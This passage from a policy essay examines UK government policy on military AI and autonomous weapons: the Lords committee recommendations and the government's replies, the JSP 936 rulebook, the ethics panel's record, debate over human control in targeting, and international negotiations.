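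The government gave a similar answer on testing. The committee thought it might be impossible to test a weapon against every situation it could encounter, and asked for standards on matters such as data quality and how people and machines work together. The government agreed that testing must be rigorous and said it would review its own standards and update them "as necessary".

### The ethics panel, spending and nuclear command

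The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. The committee wrote that it had "not found this yet to be the case" and asked the ministry to publish the ethics panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual report. The government accepted most of this. It promised to publish the minutes of all six meetings, the membership and the terms of reference, and said it was examining options for regular reporting.

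The government only partly accepted a request to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons, because it believed the panel's terms of reference already covered them. Even if they did, the panel had not been involved in the 2022 weapons policy. The government also described the panel as independent, although its chairman was Lincoln, the official responsible for carrying out the AI strategy.

The committee said the ministry must publish its annual spending on AI. The government refused for the time being, saying that AI is usually part of something larger, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. That is a fair objection to giving a precise figure, but Parliament could still have learned something from a rough one, which a minister gave two months later.

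The committee wanted Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government declined, but repeated its commitment to keep human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. The commitment covers the decision to launch, but a prime minister could still make that decision because of a false warning from an AI system. Lord Lisvane later told the Lords that an enemy might hack such a system or poison its training data, and that people might mistake its statistical correlations for facts. He also acknowledged that machine learning could make early warning more reliable, which is the main reason against a complete ban.

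The committee also asked the government to engage with the public on autonomous weapons. In its reply, the government listed events, academic contacts and the ethics panel, but in effect refused, saying that consulting or polling the public at large was "not widespread practice within Defence".

### The Lords debate

The House debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed six things, among them the commitment to human control, the plan to license operators and the review of the ethics panel. But he thought Britain needed to define autonomous weapons to be "a more serious player" and should press for an early international agreement. He said the government had accepted that it was accountable to Parliament but had not shown how this would work.

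Lord Clement-Jones was more critical. He said the ministry had acknowledged that there was a line machines should not cross in combat but had given little detail on where it was. He pointed out that the lack of a definition allowed Britain to assert that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lord Browne compared making policy this way to sewing a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour". He also noted that NATO's definition of "autonomous" leaves the word "parameters" undefined, and the ministry's case depended heavily on parameters. Lord Mitchell, another committee member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

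Several peers were closer to the government. Lord Stevens of Birmingham doubted that the ministry could isolate its AI spending, and thought it would be a mistake to regulate AI as a separate category of weapon. The Earl of Erroll worried that countries which ignore international humanitarian law (IHL) would use it to constrain those that obey it. Two of the committee's members also wanted less restraint. Lord Hamilton said he was "absolutely certain" that states would not tighten IHL, and Lord Houghton asked the minister not to let "undue caution" hold up progress.

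Earl Attlee said he was relaxed about the lack of a definition, since any definition might exclude unforeseen developments. He then argued against full autonomy. He described a case in which an enemy battalion has parked its vehicles in the open, without camouflage, and its soldiers are sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read the intelligence would see that they had given up, but a drone might detect only armoured vehicles. Attlee nevertheless thought that Ukraine would have to use fully autonomous drones if it had them, because Russian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. Attlee's points can both be true. The risk of attacking soldiers who have given up makes a rule valuable, but the need for drones that work despite jamming makes one hard to get.

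Some of the debate was about weapons that none of the definitions would cover. Baroness Hodgson, a committee member, cited reports that Israel's Lavender system had quickly identified thousands of targets in Gaza, and that each target was considered for 20 seconds. If a person approves every target, the system is not an AWS, however little time that person has. This supports Lubell's warning that a definition can draw attention away from the earlier stages of targeting.

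The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied, again refused the two main requests. He said that a definition would not make anyone's use of these weapons more lawful, and that states that flout the law could use it to constrain those that respect it. He rejected an international instrument more bluntly than the government had in its written reply, saying that agreeing one swiftly would be "a gift to our adversaries".

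Minto made concessions on other points. The ministry had just published the minutes of the ethics panel's six meetings, with its membership and terms of reference, and was considering whether outside experts could advise on more sensitive cases. It would publish "governance, accountability and reporting mechanisms" before the end of the year. He also gave spending figures: more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year, £115 million over three years, and probably about £400 million on activities beyond pure research.

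Clement-Jones asked how new international law on autonomous weapons would threaten Britain's defence interests. Minto said there was no time to deal with his many questions on international law and promised to write to him.

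## Critics' assessments and the ministry's conduct since

Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had given evidence to the committee, called the government's February 2024 reply "a public relations document" in *Proceed in Harmony*. It said the government was merely describing a course that it "had already planned to take".

That assessment is mostly right. The government welcomed proposals that suited its plans, such as better data and procurement, and rejected a definition and an international instrument, which did not suit them. Some of what it conceded was already planned. In September 2023, before the committee reported, the Ministry of Defence told its ethics panel that it wanted to publish the panel's minutes. The ministry could fairly reply that there is nothing wrong with already doing what a committee recommends. But outside pressure probably helped. According to Drone Wars UK's *Military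 AI* (2023), the ministry was still refusing to publish the minutes that August, although the panel's independent members had repeatedly asked for openness, and campaigners had to use a freedom of information request to get the papers. The ministry changed its position within a month, while the Lords were taking evidence.

Drone Wars UK also complained that the committee's members came entirely from "the core of the UK's political and security establishment" and that their report was "hardly radical". The first complaint is a fair description of a former Defence Secretary and a former head of the armed forces and, in a different sense, of a bishop. But it is a weak argument against the report, because the committee also heard from campaigners and the Red Cross. If anything, the members' backgrounds make the government's refusals harder to defend, because even people with no wish to disarm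 Britain concluded that it needed a definition.

The group's complaint about diplomacy is weaker. Peter Burt, writing for the group, noted that the government had mostly listed work with "likeminded nations" and said Britain had "clearly made no effort" to engage anyone else. But Britain's preferred forum, the CCW, includes Russia, and Russia's membership is the main reason people complain about the forum.

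Burt had a better point about Israel. The government had promised to help identify illegal uses of military AI and hold those responsible to account, yet it named Israel as a partner while Israel was reportedly using machine learning to pick targets in Gaza. The government gave its best answer in September 2025, in a response printed in the International Development Committee's *Protection not permission* (2025). It said that it consistently urged Israel to investigate incidents and had acted on export licences, but neither step was specifically about AI.

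Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, found some of the reply encouraging but told Computer Weekly that ethics was "entirely under-addressed". She thought "responsible AI" had become a substitute for harder questions and a convenient way to divide the world into responsible Western powers and irresponsible rivals. The ministry can point to its five ethical principles in response. Schwarz also predicted that human involvement would come to mean "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny". This prediction is a more useful criticism because it can be checked and because it applies even when a person approves every attack.

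The most serious charge is that the ministry could claim to have met its standard whatever happened. *Killing By Code*, Drone Wars UK's briefing on British military AI programmes, describes that standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", as "vague to the point of meaninglessness". If nobody approved a shot, the ministry can point to whoever set the weapon's parameters, and if the parameters were loose, it can say that the context allowed them. The ministry's best reply is that a policy statement only sets a direction and leaves the specifics to detailed rules, which now exist.

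### What the new rulebook requires

In February 2024 the ministry promised to publish its guidance "shortly". It had issued the guidance internally by 24 May, according to its minutes, and it published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. JSP 936 applies to ministry staff at every stage from early research to disposal, and it separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do.

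Some of the compulsory parts are about human control:

- For every agreed context of use, a team must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. If the context changes, the team must look at this again.
- The team must define the conditions in which the AI will operate and put bounds on its behaviour, which may be limits on area, time or function.
- It must analyse how the work divides between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, and ensure that humans stay accountable for the effects.
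- If the ethical risks become unacceptable, it must halt development or use until it can manage them.

This improves on the 2022 policy because a team that wanted to send drones over a town for a day would have to record how it had limited them and who would be responsible for the result. The committee had listed area and duration among the factors that a minimum standard should cover. But the ministry leaves the limits to each project, so the team could set them at the whole town and one day and still complete that part of the documentation.

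The ministry also said it would not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepted that some concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of responsible use, but thought it much more likely that a team could make any given concept comply. So the rulebook still doesn't identify any weapon that Britain has ruled out, and the ministry thinks foreign governments shouldn't expect it to.

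The ministry has a decent argument against listing prohibited systems, as Phalanx and its different modes show. But that argument doesn't apply to prohibiting uses, and the ministry could have ruled out some of those instead, such as searching a populated area for human targets with no time limit.

The ministry has a system of approvals instead of prohibitions. Each team rates the ethical risk of its project by impact and likelihood. The most serious risks go to the second permanent secretary (Lincoln's post at the time of the hearing) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while moderate and minor ones stay with the service or command that runs the project. AI in weapons gets "special attention", meaning the ministry's AI policy unit gets involved if the risk is high enough.

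The rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. This is normal in risk management, but it means a team with too much faith in its own safeguards can give a dangerous weapon a low rating and avoid the people most likely to object. The ministry recommends independent ethics assurance for risky projects but doesn't require it. It also lets teams "tailor" requirements they can't meet, provided they assess the extra risk. The cover note to the rules describes them as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

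The ministry has since given a clearer answer to Lord Browne's question about whether a black box could pass a legal review. The rulebook doesn't settle the legal point, but the ministry now accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine learning system. It says that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and it relies on testing.

For the purposes of the rulebook, the ministry also described an "autonomous system" as one that can choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". The description covers all kinds of machines, so it isn't a definition of an AWS. The ministry had worried that an official definition would become the starting point for a ban, but it wrote this working description for its engineers and stated its purpose, and it could do the same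 for weapons.

### The ethics panel since the inquiry

The ministry did roughly what it promised on transparency. At the panel's meeting in January 2024, members told the Ministry of Defence that the Lords' attention to openness had been helpful and that the ministry should publish as much as it could. It has since published minutes routinely, including the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024).

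The panel hasn't met very often, though the Ministry of Defence says on the panel's official page that it brings the experts together "several times a year". After the government's reply, the panel met in May and September 2024, in February 2025 and, for the eleventh time, on 3 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The two 2025 meetings were more than nine months apart. The ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired the December meeting in place of the second permanent secretary, so the chair was still an official.

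The government had told the Lords that the panel's remit already covered autonomous weapons. The weapons policy was not on the agenda at either of the 2024 meetings that followed. In September the members heard about training cards for AI developers, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and the 18 senior officers the ministry had made responsible for AI ethics, one for each defence organisation. Under any other business, the ethicist Peter Lee suggested discussing public perceptions of autonomous weapons and human dignity at a future meeting.

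At the May meeting, the ministry asked how it should handle AI in urgent wartime purchases, when there is little time for testing. The minutes record the view that giving up robustness and reliability for speed would be "questionable", and a suggestion that manufacturers build in "a dial for human involvement" so that users can choose how much of it they want. Such a dial would put the ministry's policy into the equipment, but it would leave the same gap as the policy, because someone would still have to decide which settings an officer may use over a city.

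### Taking the human out of the loop

At the end of May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must also be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries wouldn't care about having one. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, some officials wanted human involvement in choosing targets to become optional. Carns said his own view was consistent with existing policy and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

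Carns was probably right that he was proposing nothing new. The 2022 policy never required humans always to choose targets, since it accepted limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. News coverage nevertheless treated his proposal as a possible change of policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), for example, described British officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets.

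This is the best evidence for the critics' charge. If a minister can talk about removing people from targeting decisions without needing to change the policy, the policy wasn't what kept people involved. International lawyers told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from these decisions. One of the lawyers, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

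The pledge about fully autonomous weapons doesn't help either, because the government's definition of them uses the same undefined phrase. In a 2024 submission to the UN, which the newspaper quoted, the government finally defined them as weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement", or for which no human is responsible and accountable. It said that no state should develop them.

Carns may still have been right about the military need, which Earl Attlee had also seen in the jamming of Ukraine's drones. But an accident earlier that month shows the risk. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. One theory the Latvian military discussed was that the drones had been looking for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, a limit on where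 they could attack might have prevented the strike, but only if the drones could still determine their location.

The rules may soon change. In February 2026 the government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying that the regulations had to be "fit for the current era of threat".

### Faster targeting

Much of the ministry's recent work has been on the steps before a weapon fires. Its largest project of this kind is the Digital Targeting Web, digital services meant to link sensors, the people or systems that decide, and the weapons that attack. The ministry announced it in May 2025, and a defence review the following month included a pledge of more than £1 billion. The ministry planned to have a first working version in 2026 and deliver the web in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 assessment from a London defence think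 tank, quotes the aim of working "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

The review called the three parts of the web "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" but, as RUSI noted, gave little detail on how the ministry would build it. The word "deciders" leaves unclear who approves an attack. It could mean an officer who must approve each attack, or software that an officer may interrupt if something looks wrong. In the second case, the officer may not notice the problem in time.

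Asgard, the Army's part of this effort, has gone further. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to work on it under a four-year contract, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry calls their products "decision-supporting", and the tender focused on the "Decide" stage of finding and attacking a target. Soldiers in Estonia already use Asgard's AI agents and language models, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. In the same article Knighton, the head of the armed forces, said he wanted headquarters that are "technology enabled by people" rather than people enabled by technology.

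The ministry's pledge about fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to software that only advises a person, though that person may not have time to think. *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, a critique by a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, cites an American estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the whole team. Many of those decisions would presumably be minor, and several people would share them, but a team that worked on targets at anything like this rate would prove Schwarz right about serial acceptances.

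The ministry could answer this worry without revealing secrets, for example by stating how long an officer must have to examine a proposed target in a town, or by publishing how often officers reject the software's recommendations. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the software is extremely good or that the officers have stopped checking.

### More guardrails or more speed

In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing, openness about how the ministry puts its plans into practice, and more British effort to shape international rules. They were responding to a large expansion in military AI and autonomy. The government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the UK became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where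 it can train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

Much of the testing is already mandatory on paper, and JSP 936 also requires foreign AI to meet British policy. But the ministry writes the tests, marks them and decides who may see the results, so openness would change more than another testing rule would. It would also make the system less dependent on ministers, who don't always stay long enough to learn it. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that Wes Streeting was the third person to serve as Defence Secretary in the summer of 2026.

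Other critics think the ministry's main problem is slowness. One parliamentary committee called the British defence AI sector "under-developed" and told the ministry to cultivate it. RUSI found that the Digital Targeting Web had strong foundations, but recommended giving its leaders more authority and resources, and checking software in ways that don't delay frequent updates. These complaints are about skills, money and organisation, which loosening the rules on human control would do little to improve.

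Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* offers a more direct challenge. It argues that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms leave no time for a human decision on each attack, so oversight has to take another form. This is true of defence against missiles, but less so of attacks on buildings or parked vehicles, where the attacker usually chooses when to strike. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* also recommends faster targeting, but with robust legal and ethical safeguards, which is roughly what the ministry says it is doing.

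### International rules since 2024

In June 2025 the Commons International Development Committee, which oversees aid, recommended that Britain lead the creation of an international instrument on autonomous weapons and battlefield AI. The government's response that September began with "Agree". Seventeen months earlier, Lord Minto had told the Lords that agreeing an instrument swiftly would be a gift to Britain's adversaries.

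The explanation under that word shows little change of policy. The government referred the committee to its February 2024 reply for details. It supported the existing mandate of the CCW's expert group, which left open whether an instrument would be binding. It said the CCW was still the right forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", and presented its work there as the leadership the committee wanted. The International Development Committee had made this easy by asking Britain to help "reach a consensus", whereas the Lords had asked for swift agreement.

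The government said it opposed "any AI-enabled military capabilities" without context-appropriate human involvement, a broader category than the autonomous weapons it had referred to in 2024. Read literally, the new wording would also cover targeting software, but it adds little until the government says what involvement is appropriate.

In October 2026, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran said Britain had co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which is a wider subject than autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She was answering an MP who had asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. She talked about building understanding, reducing risks in practice and working with NATO, but didn't mention a treaty or autonomous weapons.

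The CCW conference the following month made this position harder to maintain. It pledged to draw up an instrument, using the forum and procedure that Britain had always asked for. Britain can no longer support the talks just by backing a mandate to discuss what an instrument might contain. Its negotiators will have to say whether they want binding rules, and how much a commander must know before releasing a weapon that chooses its own targets.
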